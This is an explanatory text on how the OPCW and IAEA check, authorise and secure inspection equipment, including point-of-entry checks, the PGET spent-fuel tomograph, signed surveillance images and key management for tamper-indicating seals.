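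In Britain, a small escort team, usually two officials and one technical adviser from the government's defence laboratory at Porton Down, meets the inspectors at the airport. The equipment comes in sealed bags. The adviser goes through it with one of the inspectors and checks it against the inspection mandate (the Director-General's written order for the inspection) and the list of approved equipment. Indian escorts are told to check that the seal on each container is intact and that the serial numbers match those from the secretariat. In the United States, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) handles the equipment at the point of entry, even when the inspectors are going to a commercial plant.

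The OPCW's 1997 procedures let the host examine every item of equipment. The host's officials start with the certificates and other authentication documents. They may then inspect the device and carry out any non-destructive test that helps establish whether it matches the approved description. They may also repeat the secretariat's calibration and approval steps. For a GC-MS, they could inject a known quantity of a test chemical and check whether the signal is as strong as the specification requires.

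When the host inspects software, it must not alter any stored data that the device needs to work. The host could probably copy a disk through a reader that cannot write to it, but it could not install a scanning program that changed files the analyser needs. The inspection team's leader must warn the host if a method might disable a device or interfere with its functions, and the host must take the leader's suggestions into account. The procedures do not specify who decides if the two still disagree.

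If the host excludes a device, it stays at the point of entry under joint control or a joint seal, and the inspectors get it back when they leave the country. Neither side alone can then tamper with it or swap it for another. The inspection report must record the exclusion, the host's reasons, any discussion about how to inspect the equipment, and any other incidents.

Equipment that passes may get new seals for the journey to the plant. At British plants, the inspectors work in a lockable room and seal it whenever they leave, including overnight. If the company has to enter because of a fire, it should tell the leader of the escort team as soon as possible so that the inspectors can return.

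The host can examine the equipment again at the point of exit. If the host shows that the inspectors modified a device or used it for something outside their task, and cannot settle the matter with the team leader, the device stays behind under joint control or seal until the two can resolve the matter with a representative of the secretariat. This gives the host some protection against a device that looked harmless on arrival, provided that the misuse leaves a trace.

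### What a host can learn in twelve hours

The host has little time for these checks. Under the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, it must help the team reach the site within 12 hours of arriving at the point of entry, and the equipment check must fit within that period. Britain has designated several airports as points of entry, so the team can usually land fairly near the plant. India has designated only Delhi, so the team may need another flight.

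The GC-MS leaves the host little time for testing. Its specification allows three hours to unpack, assemble and calibrate the system, and two hours to pack it up again. If the drive to the plant takes three hours, four hours remain for testing. Heating the instrument through its working range at 15 °C per minute takes about 17 minutes and cooling it takes up to 15, so the host could test around seven samples if it did nothing else. It might choose two scheduled chemicals and five ordinary ones, to check that the software reports only the scheduled ones.

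Seven correct answers would be good evidence that the instrument is in restricted mode, but weak evidence about what it stores. A program could display "absent" and still save the full spectrum in a file disguised as something else, or start saving spectra only on a certain date. A host that suspects this can search the disk, but four hours is little time to find a file that a professional has hidden.

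Reading the program is even less realistic. An operating system such as Windows has tens of millions of lines of code. A person who read one line per second for nine hours would get through 32,400, less than a thousandth of the total. The officials at the airport would not normally have the source code anyway.

The secretariat's choice of secure telephones illustrates what such checks can miss. In August 2015, it notified states of three encryption products from the Swiss company Crypto AG. In February 2020, the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported that the CIA had secretly owned Crypto AG for decades, for much of that time jointly with German intelligence, and that the company had sold governments machines whose encryption the agencies could break. This does not show that the OPCW's devices had such a weakness. But many governments had used the company's machines for years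 without finding the flaw, and an official with an afternoon in The Hague or an hour at an airport would have had almost no chance of finding it.

The point-of-entry check is therefore best treated as an identity check, as the treaty describes it. Officials can establish that the device is the expected model, that its seals are intact, and perhaps that its software matches a reference copy. They can do this quickly because someone has already examined the reference copy. Annex 2 goes further and requires that the host be able to verify the analyser's suppression on arrival, which is probably not possible for complex software. Locking up the disk is the better safeguard, since it still works if the host has misjudged the program.

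### How a host could misuse exclusion

A host with something to hide could use the same checks to keep out an instrument that would find it. The inspection of the equipment has to establish "to the satisfaction of" the host that a device meets its description, so the host decides whether the device passes. A long specification also gives the host more grounds for rejection. Under the 2010 list, the inspectors' laptop must have a screen of 15 to 17 inches. The OPCW's 2016 list of purchases shows the Dell E6410 as the only notebook under the computer entry that was still in use, and Dell sold that model with a 14.1-inch screen. A host looking for a pretext could have rejected the laptop for its screen size.

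The rules limit what the host can do. It must let a device onto the site if the device matches its description and has its authentication. Separate rules apply to challenge inspections, which one member demands because it suspects another. Subject to the Convention's other provisions, approved equipment is also inviolable, so officials cannot confiscate a laptop or take it away to study. The 12-hour limit restricts how long a host can obstruct by working slowly. The host must also give its reasons, which go into a report that the Director-General will see.

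None of these limits gives the inspectors a replacement for an excluded instrument. They can ask to use equipment already on site, and the host must comply as far as it can. But then they depend on an analyser that belongs to the party they are inspecting, so excluding an instrument can leave them worse off even if everyone follows the rules.

The Convention sets a deadline for objecting to an inspector but none for objecting to equipment. A state can reject an individual inspector in advance, but once it has received notice of an inspection, it cannot have a designated inspector removed from that team. The OPCW's background paper reports that many states had rejected individual inspectors by the end of 2002. By contrast, a host can keep quiet about a model of equipment for years and then object to it when the inspectors land. It would be reasonable to require states to object to a model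 during familiarisation, and to allow objections at the airport only for defects in the particular unit, such as a broken seal or a wrong serial number.

A host can also admit a device but restrict its use, which is less conspicuous than excluding it. The OPCW's list allows states to limit the use of certain items to protect confidential information or for safety, and to write these limits into the agreement for a particular facility. A state that limits use to protect confidential information must still fulfil its obligation to demonstrate compliance. If the limit is for safety, the two sides should adopt an alternative procedure that achieves the inspection's goals. Both conditions are better for inspectors than any that applies to an excluded device, because they oblige the host to help find another way.

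There appears to be no public record of a dispute over an excluded device. The OPCW carried out 1,327 inspections in 51 states up to the end of 2002, counting each change of inspectors at the plants destroying weapons. The executive summary of its background paper lists problems with national legislation, visas, aircraft clearances and the transport of samples, but no exclusion of equipment. This suggests that exclusions were rare or had little effect in those years, but it does not rule them out, because the inspection reports that would record them are confidential. Those inspections were also routine, and the host had usually declared the plant itself and had little reason to fear the result. No state has yet demanded a challenge inspection, in which the host would be much more tempted to find fault with an analyser.

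## How the IAEA tests and authorises a monitoring device

The IAEA secretariat alone decides whether a type of device is good enough to use. A state that receives IAEA inspectors has no list like the OPCW's to check a device against when it arrives. Its say over equipment comes from its own safeguards agreement, which lets it negotiate over what the agency installs in a particular building.

### What the agreements allow

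States' comprehensive safeguards agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty cover all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. These agreements follow a model, INFCIRC/153, which the IAEA published in 1972 and the *NPT Briefing Book* (2026) reprints. Paragraph 6 requires the agency to "take full account of technological developments" and to use instruments as far as "present or future technology permits". The IAEA's agreement with Iran contains the same clause as Article 6. A state that signed such an agreement in the 1970s therefore accepted in principle that inspectors would use instruments that had not yet been invented.

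Paragraph 74 allows inspectors to measure nuclear material independently, use surveillance and containment (in practice, cameras and seals), and use "other objective methods" that have been demonstrated to be technically feasible. It does not specify who decides whether a method's feasibility has been demonstrated.

Paragraph 75 lets the agency arrange to use its own equipment for measurement and surveillance. But the agency can install that equipment only if the state has agreed and the two have written this into the Subsidiary Arrangements, the document that sets out in detail how the agreement applies. The same condition applies to seals. The agency and the state can change the Subsidiary Arrangements without amending the agreement, so they can add a new camera by mutual consent.

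This consent is worth a lot, because the model also limits how much time inspectors can spend on site. For reactors, routine inspections may take up an average of one-sixth of an inspector-year per reactor. An inspector-year is 300 days with at most eight hours of access each, so the limit is

$$\frac{300}{6} \times 8 = 400 \text{ hours}$$

out of the 8,760 hours in a year, or less than 5%. Cameras and seals cover the rest. If a state refuses a camera, the IAEA cannot fill the gap with people.

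Refusing carries risks for the state, however. If a step is urgent and essential, the Board of Governors can call on the state to take it without delay, even while the state and the agency are still arguing about it. If the Board finds that the agency cannot verify that nuclear material has stayed out of weapons, it can report this to the UN Security Council.

Under the model agreement, the Director General must propose each inspector to the state by name, and the state has 30 days to accept or object. There is no such procedure for a type of device.

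### Methods and devices

The Model Additional Protocol of 1997 gives inspectors access to more places, normally with 24 hours' notice and sometimes with only two hours. Article 6 lists what they may do during this "complementary access", such as looking around, taking environmental samples and using radiation detectors. At most of these places, they may also use other "objective measures", but only if these are technically feasible, the Board has agreed to their use, and the agency has consulted the state. The agency does not need the state's consent, and the state may well have no vote on the 35-member Board.

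| What the IAEA wants to do | Provision | Whose agreement it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Bring a portable instrument to a routine inspection | INFCIRC/153, paragraphs 74 and 75(d) | Nobody's for the type of instrument; the agency arranges its use with the state |
| Install an instrument or attach a seal | INFCIRC/153, paragraph 75(d) and (e) | The state's, in the Subsidiary Arrangements |
| Use a radiation detector during complementary access | Additional Protocol, Article 6(a) to (c) | Nobody's beyond the protocol itself |
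| Use a further objective measure during complementary access | Additional Protocol, Article 6(a) to (c) | The Board's, after consultation with the state |
| Use a further measure where environmental samples from a place of the agency's choosing left a question open | Additional Protocol, Article 6(d) | The state's |
| Take environmental samples across a wide area | Additional Protocol, Article 9 | The Board's, after consultation with the state |

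The Board's agreement under Article 6 concerns methods. A better radiation detector does not need it, because the article already permits radiation detectors as a class. Neither INFCIRC/153 nor the protocol provides for member states to vote on a list of devices, and the published descriptions of authorisation include no such vote. The IAEA showed delegates a new instrument for spent nuclear fuel in a presentation on the sidelines of the General Conference.

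It is not always obvious whether something is a new method or only a new device. If inspectors wanted to map a room with a laser scanner during complementary access, the scan could be classed as a more precise form of visual observation, which Article 6 already allows, or as a further measure that has to go to the Board. As with the OPCW's AirTag, the outcome depends largely on who classifies it first.

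The IAEA had to make a much larger classification of this kind in the 1990s, when it set out to strengthen safeguards under Programme 93+2. The secretariat divided its proposals into two parts. It believed its existing legal authority covered Part 1, which included environmental sampling and satellite imagery, according to the IAEA's account of the Additional Protocol. Part 2 needed new authority and led to the protocol. According to the IAEA's report to the 1996 General Conference, the Board received the package in June 1995 and "noted" the secretariat's intention to proceed with Part 1, on the understanding that consultations would clarify states' concerns.

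Noting the secretariat's intention to use environmental sampling was weaker than approving the method. Sampling can reveal what a plant has been doing from tiny traces of dust, so it matters far more to a state than a new model of camera, yet the secretariat introduced it without asking for new authority. Two years later, Article 6 explicitly required the Board's agreement for further measures, perhaps because the members wanted more control over them.

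### From a requirement to an authorisation

The authorisation of a device involves roughly six steps, although prototypes go back and forth between the middle ones:

1. a user requirement;
2. laboratory and environmental tests;
3. an independent vulnerability assessment;
4. a trial at a nuclear facility;
5. documentation and training;
6. authorisation for inspection use.

IAEA staff first define what inspectors need. Much of the development then happens in member states' support programmes, through which governments contribute money, experts and test sites. There were 22 of these programmes in January 2022, according to the IAEA's *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023*. Staff write a task proposal, and if a support programme accepts it, an IAEA officer and a national contact run the task together.

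Good requirements also state what a device must not have. In *Cybersecurity for Safeguards* (2017), Haddal, DeLand and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory that also works on safeguards, recommend checking requirements for connections the device does not need, such as Bluetooth or USB. They warn against relying on software to switch off an unwanted feature, because software can switch it back on, perhaps without the user noticing. The OPCW publishes such prohibitions in its list, which every member can read.

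The IAEA tests whether a device meets its specification, how reliable it is, how easily it can be transported and, above all, whether inspectors can use it in a nuclear facility. Its handbook summarises these criteria but does not give pass marks like those the OPCW publishes.

The IAEA also tests prototypes in working facilities, where it looks at how easy the device is to use, how it affects operations, and what concerns the operator has. An inspected party can influence the design at this stage. But the trial site's operator is only one of many that will later host the device, and it is probably more cooperative than most.

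Before the secretariat authorises the device, it needs evidence on four points, as Haddal and colleagues describe them:

- the device meets the user requirements, and the testers have fully characterised its performance;
- experts have assessed its vulnerability, data security, usability and expected reliability;
- suitable user documentation exists;
- the IAEA has identified and dealt with training needs.

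The IAEA also considers whether the device is affordable. The whole process often takes several years. The device's origin does not matter. For example, an undated article in Nuclear Engineering International describes two instruments that sort gamma rays by energy, one from the German support programme and the other a commercial product that the IAEA tested and evaluated.

The IAEA also tests individual systems in Vienna before installing them. For unattended systems, the test typically lasts 90 days, the usual interval between inspectors' visits. This is a good way to find wrong settings and parts that fail early, but it proves less about long-term reliability than one might think. Suppose a system breaks down at random, on average once a year. Its chance of getting through the test is

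$$e^{-90/365} \approx 0.78,$$

so almost four in five such systems would pass. Once installed, more than one in five would then fail before the inspectors' next visit. The test is also weak evidence against tampering, since an attacker can design a compromised system to behave well until it reaches the plant.

Much of the procedure is not public. The secretariat's technical services division set out the rules in a May 2015 document, which the IAEA does not appear to have published. Outsiders generally cannot see the test reports, the pass marks or the name of the official who signs the decision. Even Haddal and colleagues wrote that they had limited knowledge of how the IAEA's equipment is made, delivered and retired.

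### Attacking the device on purpose

A vulnerability assessment, in which experts look for ways to deceive or alter a device, matters more for safeguards equipment than for most other equipment. The IAEA cannot control who gets near an installed camera, whereas an ordinary company controls access to its computers, which keeps them relatively safe once they are in use. The market for safeguards equipment is also so small that a supplier's employee can often guess who ordered a device, which makes the device easier to target.

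In the method that Haddal and colleagues propose, the experts first collect information on the device's functions, operating procedures and user training. They then work out who has access to it at each stage of its life, from the first drawings to disposal, and what each person could do with that access. Finally, they suggest countermeasures and rank them by cost and effectiveness. This method is a proposal, not the IAEA's own manual, but any serious assessment has to answer the same questions. The experts should normally also get sample devices to take apart and design documents that outsiders lack, because a device that relies on secret drawings for its security will not stay secure for long.

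For a camera, they would check whether someone could open the housing without leaving a trace, change a picture before the camera protects it, or make a broken camera report that it is working properly. They would also look for ways to intercept sensitive data, which matters to the host as much as to the IAEA. An attack can succeed without fooling the inspectors if it wastes their time on false inconsistencies or embarrasses the IAEA.

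The team that assesses a device comes from a different support programme than the one developing it. This helps because engineers tend to test for the attacks they had in mind when designing the device. However, the testers are independent only of the developers, not of governments. If a support programme's experts find three weaknesses, their government could report two and keep the third secret for its own use or an ally's. Nothing public suggests that this has happened, although it would be very hard to detect. Adding a second team from a country with different interests would reduce the risk, but would also give another government a close look at the device.

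The developers then correct the weaknesses. A correction to one part of a program can easily create a vulnerability in another, so the testers should look at the corrected version. Haddal and colleagues warn that changes made after the assessment can introduce new risks, and they recommend a further assessment after any modification and before the device goes into use.

The IAEA has good reason to restrict the reports, because they list weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. Even after a design is corrected, older units may stay in plants for years. But secrecy also means that states have to trust the secretariat about the quality of the assessment. The IAEA could probably publish who tested a device, for how long and against what kind of attacker without revealing much that would help an attacker.

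### Thirteen years for a tomograph

The passive gamma emission tomograph, or PGET, has a better documented history than most IAEA devices. It makes an image of the inside of a spent fuel assembly, a bundle of long metal tubes, called pins, that hold the fuel. Spent fuel contains plutonium, and a state that wanted some could remove a few pins and replace them with dummies.

Older instruments are not good at finding this. One measures the gamma rays above an assembly and compares them with those above the gap beside it, which shows that spent fuel is present. Another looks at the faint ultraviolet glow that radiation produces in the surrounding water. It might seem enough to measure an assembly's total radiation more carefully. But an assembly for a VVER-440, a Soviet-designed reactor, has 126 pins, so removing one reduces the total by about

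$$\frac{1}{126} \approx 0.8\%,$$

and the IAEA's handbook gives the accuracy of such measurements as a few per cent.

Inspectors lower the PGET into the storage pond, where its ring-shaped head surrounds the assembly. *A Prototype for Passive Gamma Emission Tomography* (2014) describes a head with two banks of 104 detectors each. Each detector sees only a narrow strip of the assembly, and the banks rotate around it to view it from many directions. If $a(x)$ is the strength of the source at point $x$ along a strip, and $\mu$ is how strongly the material absorbs gamma rays, the detector records roughly

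$$p = \int a(x)\, e^{-\int_x^{D} \mu\, d\ell}\, dx,$$

where $D$ is the position of the detector. The exponential is the fraction of gamma rays that get from $x$ to the detector. A computer then looks for the map of sources that best explains all the readings, much as a hospital scanner does, except that here the radiation comes from the object itself. A missing pin should appear as a dark spot.

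The fuel blocks much of its own radiation, which makes pins in the middle of an assembly hard to see. A single pin absorbs more than half of the caesium-137 gamma rays that cross its full width. Europium-154 emits more penetrating gamma rays, but its half-life is only 8.6 years, against 30 for caesium-137. After 40 years in storage, about 40% of the caesium remains but only 4% of the europium. A device that works on small or young assemblies therefore may not work on large or old ones.

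Finland, Sweden and Hungary had worked on the technique in an earlier joint task. Construction of a full prototype began in 2004, and teams tested it in four campaigns between 2009 and 2014. In October 2014, the developers reported that the device had proven able to detect a single missing or substituted pin in assemblies from boiling-water reactors and from the VVER-440. They did not claim the same for the larger square assemblies that most Western pressurised-water reactors use.

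The developers expected to finish their task that year, but the IAEA did not authorise the device until December 2017. Meanwhile, a separate project examined how well gamma-ray tomography could find partial defects. The project reported to the IAEA in October 2016, and one of its aims was to determine independently how many active pins an assembly contains (Jacobsson, Smith and colleagues, 2017, *Outcomes of the JNT 1955 Phase I Viability Study*). The developers also upgraded the prototype and tested it again in Sweden and Finland in early 2017.

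In one five-minute measurement, the authorised version counts neutrons and gamma rays, measures the energies of the gamma rays, and makes the image, according to *Verification of Spent Nuclear Fuel Using Passive Gamma Emission Tomography (PGET)* (2018). The IAEA adds that, unlike the older tools, the device can confirm that no pins are missing from an assembly in a closed container.

This record is convincing, but most of it comes from people close to the project. *Application of Passive Gamma Emission Tomography (PGET)* (Lebrun, Honkamaa and colleagues, 2018) has IAEA staff and people from the Finnish nuclear regulator and the Swedish support programme among its authors. Two of them, Honkamaa and White, also helped write the viability study. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, and it does not make the results wrong. But much of the independent scrutiny then has to come from the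 separate assessment of whether the device can be deceived, and no results of such an assessment appear to be public for the PGET.

Detecting a missing pin is also only half of what inspectors need, because the device must rarely report one that is not missing. If it wrongly flagged each intact pin with a probability of just 0.1%, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a VVER-440 assembly would be

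$$1 - 0.999^{126} \approx 12\%.$$

At that rate, inspectors checking 100 correctly declared assemblies would have to investigate about a dozen of them. A user requirement for such a device should therefore set a maximum false-alarm rate as well as a minimum detection rate.

### What remains to settle at each plant

The decision of December 2017 allowed inspectors to use the PGET but did not settle when they would put it into a particular pond or who would move the fuel. Under INFCIRC/153, inspectors may not operate any part of a facility or direct its staff, so they must ask the operator to do anything that requires the plant's machinery. The agency must also avoid undue interference with the plant and respect the management practices that keep it safe.

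Measuring 1,000 fuel assemblies at five minutes each takes about 83 hours, not counting the time needed to move them. An operator that needs its fuel crane for other work has a legitimate reason to bargain over how many assemblies the inspectors measure and when.

An installed device requires even more arrangements. The IAEA's Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS), a camera system, took more than five years to develop. Hadfi (2014), in *Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS)*, reports that the agency planned to replace more than 1,200 cameras with it over four to five years. That is about five a week, all in facilities the agency does not own. Outdated infrastructure at the facilities caused many problems. For new plants, the agency worked with states, regulators and operators during construction. Where another inspectorate or the state also uses the pictures, the parties need procedures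 for sharing them.

The IAEA could not have settled these questions when it authorised the camera, since a bracket that suits one storage hall may block a crane in another. But a state that dislikes the camera for other reasons can also raise practical objections about cables and brackets, and the IAEA may find it hard to tell which objections are sincere.

### Speed and the states' smaller say

Unlike the OPCW, the IAEA does not have to wait for member states to vote before it approves equipment, but for a new kind of instrument this saves relatively little time. The PGET took thirteen years from the start of the prototype to authorisation, and engineering took up most of that. The OPCW's members took 417 days to approve a temperature logger. If the PGET had needed the same procedure after its technical tests, the thirteen years would have grown by less than a tenth.

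The advantage is much larger for revisions. If engineers can correct a fault in a camera's software in two months, waiting for an annual conference would take far longer than the correction. The IAEA can authorise the corrected type itself, although a new vulnerability assessment may still delay it.

States without a vote can still have influence, but some have more than others. The 22 support programmes give some governments an early and detailed view of new devices, but the IAEA has more than 170 members. A state without a programme may first learn the details of a device when the agency wants to use it there. Under the OPCW's procedures, such a state would see both the specification and the model beforehand.

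The PGET shows how much a state can gain from helping to develop a device. Finland and Sweden helped develop it, and both plan to bury their spent fuel deep underground. The IAEA expects the PGET to be useful at the plants that will pack spent fuel for burial. When inspectors use it on Finnish and Swedish fuel, both states will already know the instrument unusually well. That should make it easier for them to trust it, but they will also know its limits better than almost anyone else.

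An individual host still has more control over an installed IAEA device than over the approved equipment that OPCW inspectors bring, because the IAEA needs the host's consent to install the device.

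## How the IAEA protects and authenticates the data from installed devices

A camera in a spent fuel hall depends on the plant it monitors for electricity, lighting and often a network connection, and the plant's managers decide who works near it.

Tolk and Zendel (2009), in *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment*, say that designers of IAEA equipment should expect an opponent who has the resources of a state and knows everything about the system except the passwords and secret keys. The opponent can probably get a copy of the device to practise on, and can make an exact replacement for any enclosure damaged during a break-in. The opponent can also reach every cable outside the sealed housings. The device's security therefore depends on its keys and the housing around them.

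### From the sensor to Vienna

The IAEA sets the interval between the camera's pictures so that at least two would show a moving object, because a single picture would not show which way it was going. For example, if lifting a fuel assembly out of the pond and removing it takes at least twenty minutes, the camera could take a picture every ten minutes.

In the IAEA's current camera, the image sensor and the security electronics sit together in a sealed core. The camera signs each picture there, before the picture travels along any cable where somebody could swap it. In outline, the camera joins picture number $i$ to the number itself, the time $t_i$ and its own identity, and signs the fingerprint of the whole:

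$$s_i = \mathrm{Sign}_k\big(H(\text{image}_i,\ i,\ t_i,\ \text{camera})\big).$$

For example, picture 5,000, taken on Tuesday at 14:00, might show a transport cask that should not be there. If somebody paints out the cask, the picture's fingerprint changes and the signature no longer matches. If they send the picture from the previous Tuesday instead, its signature is valid, but it has the number 3,992 and last week's date. If they delete picture 5,000, the IAEA in Vienna receives 4,999 and 5,001 and notices the gap, but cannot tell from it that the missing picture showed a cask.

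Deleting every picture after number 4,999 is harder to interpret, because there is no later picture to reveal a gap in the numbering. The inspectorate sees only that pictures have stopped arriving, which could also mean a power cut. This is one reason installed devices also send "state of health" data, such as battery level, temperature and signs of tampering. According to the IAEA's 2011 handbook, technical staff review these data daily for systems that transmit them, but the review can be delayed by up to three working days. An alarm on a Friday evening might therefore wait until the middle of the following week.

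The time stamp is accurate only if the camera's clock is. If the camera took its time from the plant's network, the host could shift the clock and get valid signatures on false times. The handbook therefore calls for trustworthy clocks or a trusted time-stamping service.

A signature does not hide the picture, so the camera may also encrypt it. This matters to the host because pictures of its plant travel over the public internet. Under IAEA policy, states have a right to know what kind of information the equipment transmits and to have it suitably encrypted. The IAEA also has reasons to keep some data from the host. For example, an attacker who saw a report of a weak backup battery would know when to cut the main supply.

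Even when the data is encrypted, an observer can tell that the camera has sent something. If the camera takes extra pictures whenever the scene changes, a host that monitors the network traffic could walk through the hall at different speeds and learn which movements the camera misses. Tolk and Zendel warn about the same problem with a motion sensor that triggers a camera, and recommend disguising the trigger signal.

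The camera also stores its pictures locally, so they can survive a broken connection. The memory card in an older IAEA model held up to 150,000 pictures, enough for nearly three years at one every ten minutes. At one a minute it would fill in 104 days, not much longer than the usual three months between visits. A host that destroys the camera can destroy the stored pictures too, but it cannot delete pictures that have already reached Vienna. This is a strong argument for transmitting pictures as they are taken.

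In Vienna, software checks the signatures, decrypts the pictures and searches them for changes in the scene. One picture every ten minutes from each of 1,400 cameras would come to 201,600 a day, too many for people to look at one by one. *Next Generation Surveillance Review (NGSR)* describes the newer review program, which can play pictures from old and new cameras in sync, so an inspector can follow a cask from one camera's view into the next. The inspector then compares what happened with what the operator declared.

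These protections help only if the IAEA receives the pictures. In June 2021 an attack damaged IAEA cameras at Karaj, an Iranian site that makes centrifuges, and Iran blamed Israel. Al-Monitor's *Iran will permit IAEA to replace damaged cameras at nuclear site* (2021) reports that Iran and the IAEA agreed in December to reinstall cameras there. But an Iranian official said the IAEA could not examine the pictures until other countries lifted their sanctions, according to the American broadcaster TEGNA. Signatures could later show whether anyone had altered those pictures, but they could not make Iran hand them over or replace the pictures missed between the attack and the reinstallation.

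### A correctly signed picture of the wrong thing

If someone holds a photograph in front of the lens, the camera will sign the resulting image as it would any real scene. One defence is to place cameras so that each is in another's view. An intruder then has to block both cameras in the interval between two pictures, or be seen approaching one of them. Distance can also reveal the photograph, which would be a few centimetres from the lens, while the far wall may be 30 metres away. In 2011 the IAEA was developing a laser range finder for its older cameras to detect this difference. Its more recent list of funding priorities, *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification*, includes non-optical surveillance as a possible capability of future cameras.

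In *Authentication Approaches for Standoff Video Surveillance*, Baldwin, Sickafoose and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories proposed in 2014 shining light into the scene in a pattern that the host cannot predict, and then looking for that pattern in the picture. They were working on a special case, a camera that stands behind a shield wall and receives its image through a pipe several metres long, which gives an intruder even more room to insert a false picture. In the laboratory they fitted a safeguards camera with a relay lens, mirrors and four light-emitting diodes of different colours, two of them infrared. A blue spot of light on a toolbox was visible to the naked eye even in a brightly lit room.

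If the camera switched each of the four diodes on or off at random, there would be 16 possible patterns per picture. Somebody who had prepared a false sequence in advance would have to guess five patterns in a row, with a chance of

$$\left(\frac{1}{16}\right)^5 \approx \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

But a paper photograph also reflects light, so it would show a spot too. Because the paper is so close, the spot would probably be too bright or in the wrong place, and the software would have to check its brightness and position. Baldwin and colleagues had not yet automated the image processing, so the experiment shows the idea is feasible but doesn't show how often it would catch a skilled forger.

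None of these methods can detect a fake object in the real hall. An operator could replace a fuel assembly with a dummy of the same shape while the camera is out of action, and the camera would then take authentic pictures of the dummy. A camera can only show that an assembly has not moved since inspectors measured it, so its pictures are only as reliable as the last measurement and the unbroken record after it.

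### Who makes the keys and who holds them

A valid signature proves little if someone other than the camera can produce it. *Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption* (Coram, Hymel and colleagues) traces how Sandia changed its handling of keys over four generations of an electronic seal. The battery-powered seal holds a container shut with a loop of optical fibre. Opening the container breaks the loop, and the seal then sends a message to the inspectorate through the plant's own network.

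In the original version, the seal and the inspectorate's computer shared two secret keys, one for signing and one for encryption, which staff loaded by hand. Anyone who copied the keys from either end, or in transit, could forge messages. If the IAEA's more than 1,400 cameras and 400 other sensors all worked this way, the agency would have to guard at least 3,600 keys. But the design used little power, so the battery lasted for years, and its simple electronics were easier to examine for hidden features.

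Sandia then had the seal generate its own pair of signing keys and keep the private key inside. This removed the private key from the inspectorate's offices but opened a different hole, because the seal had to send its public key through a network that the operator controls. The operator could intercept that key and send Vienna one of its own instead. When the seal later reported that someone had opened the container, the operator could change the message to "closed" and sign it with the matching private key. Vienna would check the signature against the false public key and find that it fitted. (The operator would also need the encryption key, but staff still loaded that one by hand, so someone could steal it.)

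The remedy is a signing authority, a separate device that the IAEA keeps in a secure place such as its headquarters. Web browsers recognise a bank's site in a similar way. Before a seal leaves for the plant, the authority signs the seal's public key. The IAEA then needs only the authority's public key to recognise any seal that joins the network. The operator can still intercept a seal's public key, but cannot get the authority to sign a replacement. The authority's private key is easier to guard than 3,600 separate secrets, but its theft would do far more damage, because the thief could create any number of apparently genuine seals.

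The seal can use the same method to check that its commands come from the inspectorate. This check matters for cameras too, because the IAEA can remotely set a device's clock, change how often it records and update its software. An attacker who could order a camera to take only one picture every six hours could hide activity between pictures without forging any.

In the latest version, the seal and the inspectorate agree on a new encryption key whenever they need one. Each side contributes half of the key and sends it encrypted with a temporary key that both then discard. Someone who records the traffic and later extracts the permanent key from a discarded seal still cannot read the recording. Sandia planned to have this version in all its monitoring devices, including a camera and a motion detector, by the end of 2016. The IAEA does not appear to have published a comparable account of who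 controls the keys for its own cameras.

### Opened housings, power cuts and repairs

An enclosure must make it very difficult to enter undetected, but it does not have to keep an intruder out. Some enclosures have thin glass fibres in their walls that break if somebody drills through, and others use patterned or brittle materials that are hard to repair invisibly. Seals join the movable parts. Inspectors examine the surfaces when they visit, so designers try to limit the area that needs examining.

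Some devices also destroy their keys when they detect an intrusion. Sandia's seal then switches to a default key, and the IAEA detects the change in Vienna. The signal-splitting box described in *EDAS Technology and Commercialization* (Hymel and Thomas, 2016) destroys its key in about 50 millionths of a second. It checks for voltages above 4.0 or below 2.1 volts and for temperatures above 95 °C or below −35 °C. It checks for extreme cold because chilling a memory chip can preserve its contents long enough for someone to read them.

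An accident such as a flat battery might set off the same alarm as an attack, and once the key is gone the inspectorate can't authenticate the device's data, whatever the cause. Designers have to choose how often they are willing to lose a device to a false alarm in order to stop a host from tampering.

Batteries carry a device through ordinary power cuts. One of the IAEA's older multi-camera systems could run for about 48 hours without outside power, and a portable camera could run for up to 100 days. The clock needs a battery of its own. In the first field trial of Sandia's splitter, the time reset whenever the power failed, so the box would have put wrong times on genuine data. The next version has a battery for its clock and its private key, and the clock is accurate to five parts in a million. Over 90 days it can drift by at most

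$$90 \times 86{,}400 \times 5 \times 10^{-6} \approx 39 \text{ seconds}.$$

If a camera stops taking pictures for longer than it would take to remove a fuel assembly, the IAEA has lost track of the material. Where the material is difficult to measure again, the IAEA often uses two devices that are unlikely to fail for the same reason, such as a seal and a camera. If each has a 5% chance of failing in a given period and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.25%. The chance is much higher for two cameras on the same electrical circuit, because one switch can stop both.

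The IAEA also expects the state to report any seal broken by accident or in an emergency by the fastest means available, unless the two have agreed otherwise. Under the IAEA's 2022 glossary, a broken seal or a missing picture does not by itself mean that material is gone. The IAEA measures the material again to find out.

Getting a suspect device back into service takes longer than replacing the seal. The IAEA does not appear to have published a full procedure, but its rules and Sandia's advice suggest roughly this order:

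1. The inspectorate treats all data since the device's last successful check as unproven, except for data that had already arrived safely before the fault.
2. Technicians examine the housing, cables and seals and try to find the cause.
3. They replace any doubtful part and compare the software's fingerprint with a reference copy.
4. The device generates new keys in a place that the inspectorate controls, and the inspectorate stops accepting the old ones.
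5. Inspectors measure the material again, reseal the device and restart the record.

The exception in the first step depends on knowing when the fault began. If a thief copied the key in March and inspectors discover the theft in May, the pictures that reached Vienna in April may be forgeries. The modular design of the IAEA's current camera reduces the work, because other people can replace parts outside the sealed core without affecting the authenticity of the data. This saving does not apply if somebody has opened the core.

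### Instruments that the operator also uses

Operators of large automated plants often need the same measurements for their own business that the IAEA needs for verification. Under the model safeguards agreement, the agency should also avoid unnecessary duplication. Sharing equipment saves money and floor space and can reduce inspectors' radiation exposure. But the inspected party also gains detailed knowledge of an instrument meant to detect its own cheating.

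Each arrangement for joint-use equipment needs the approval of the IAEA's Deputy Director General for safeguards. In addition to the assessment of the device before its authorisation, experts must examine the system for weaknesses in how the parties will share it. The equipment stays under IAEA seals or common seals, and the other party may not open it unless the IAEA is present. Only the IAEA installs software updates. The arrangement should also specify who does the calibration and routine maintenance, because an operator cannot simply repair a shared scale that breaks down at night.

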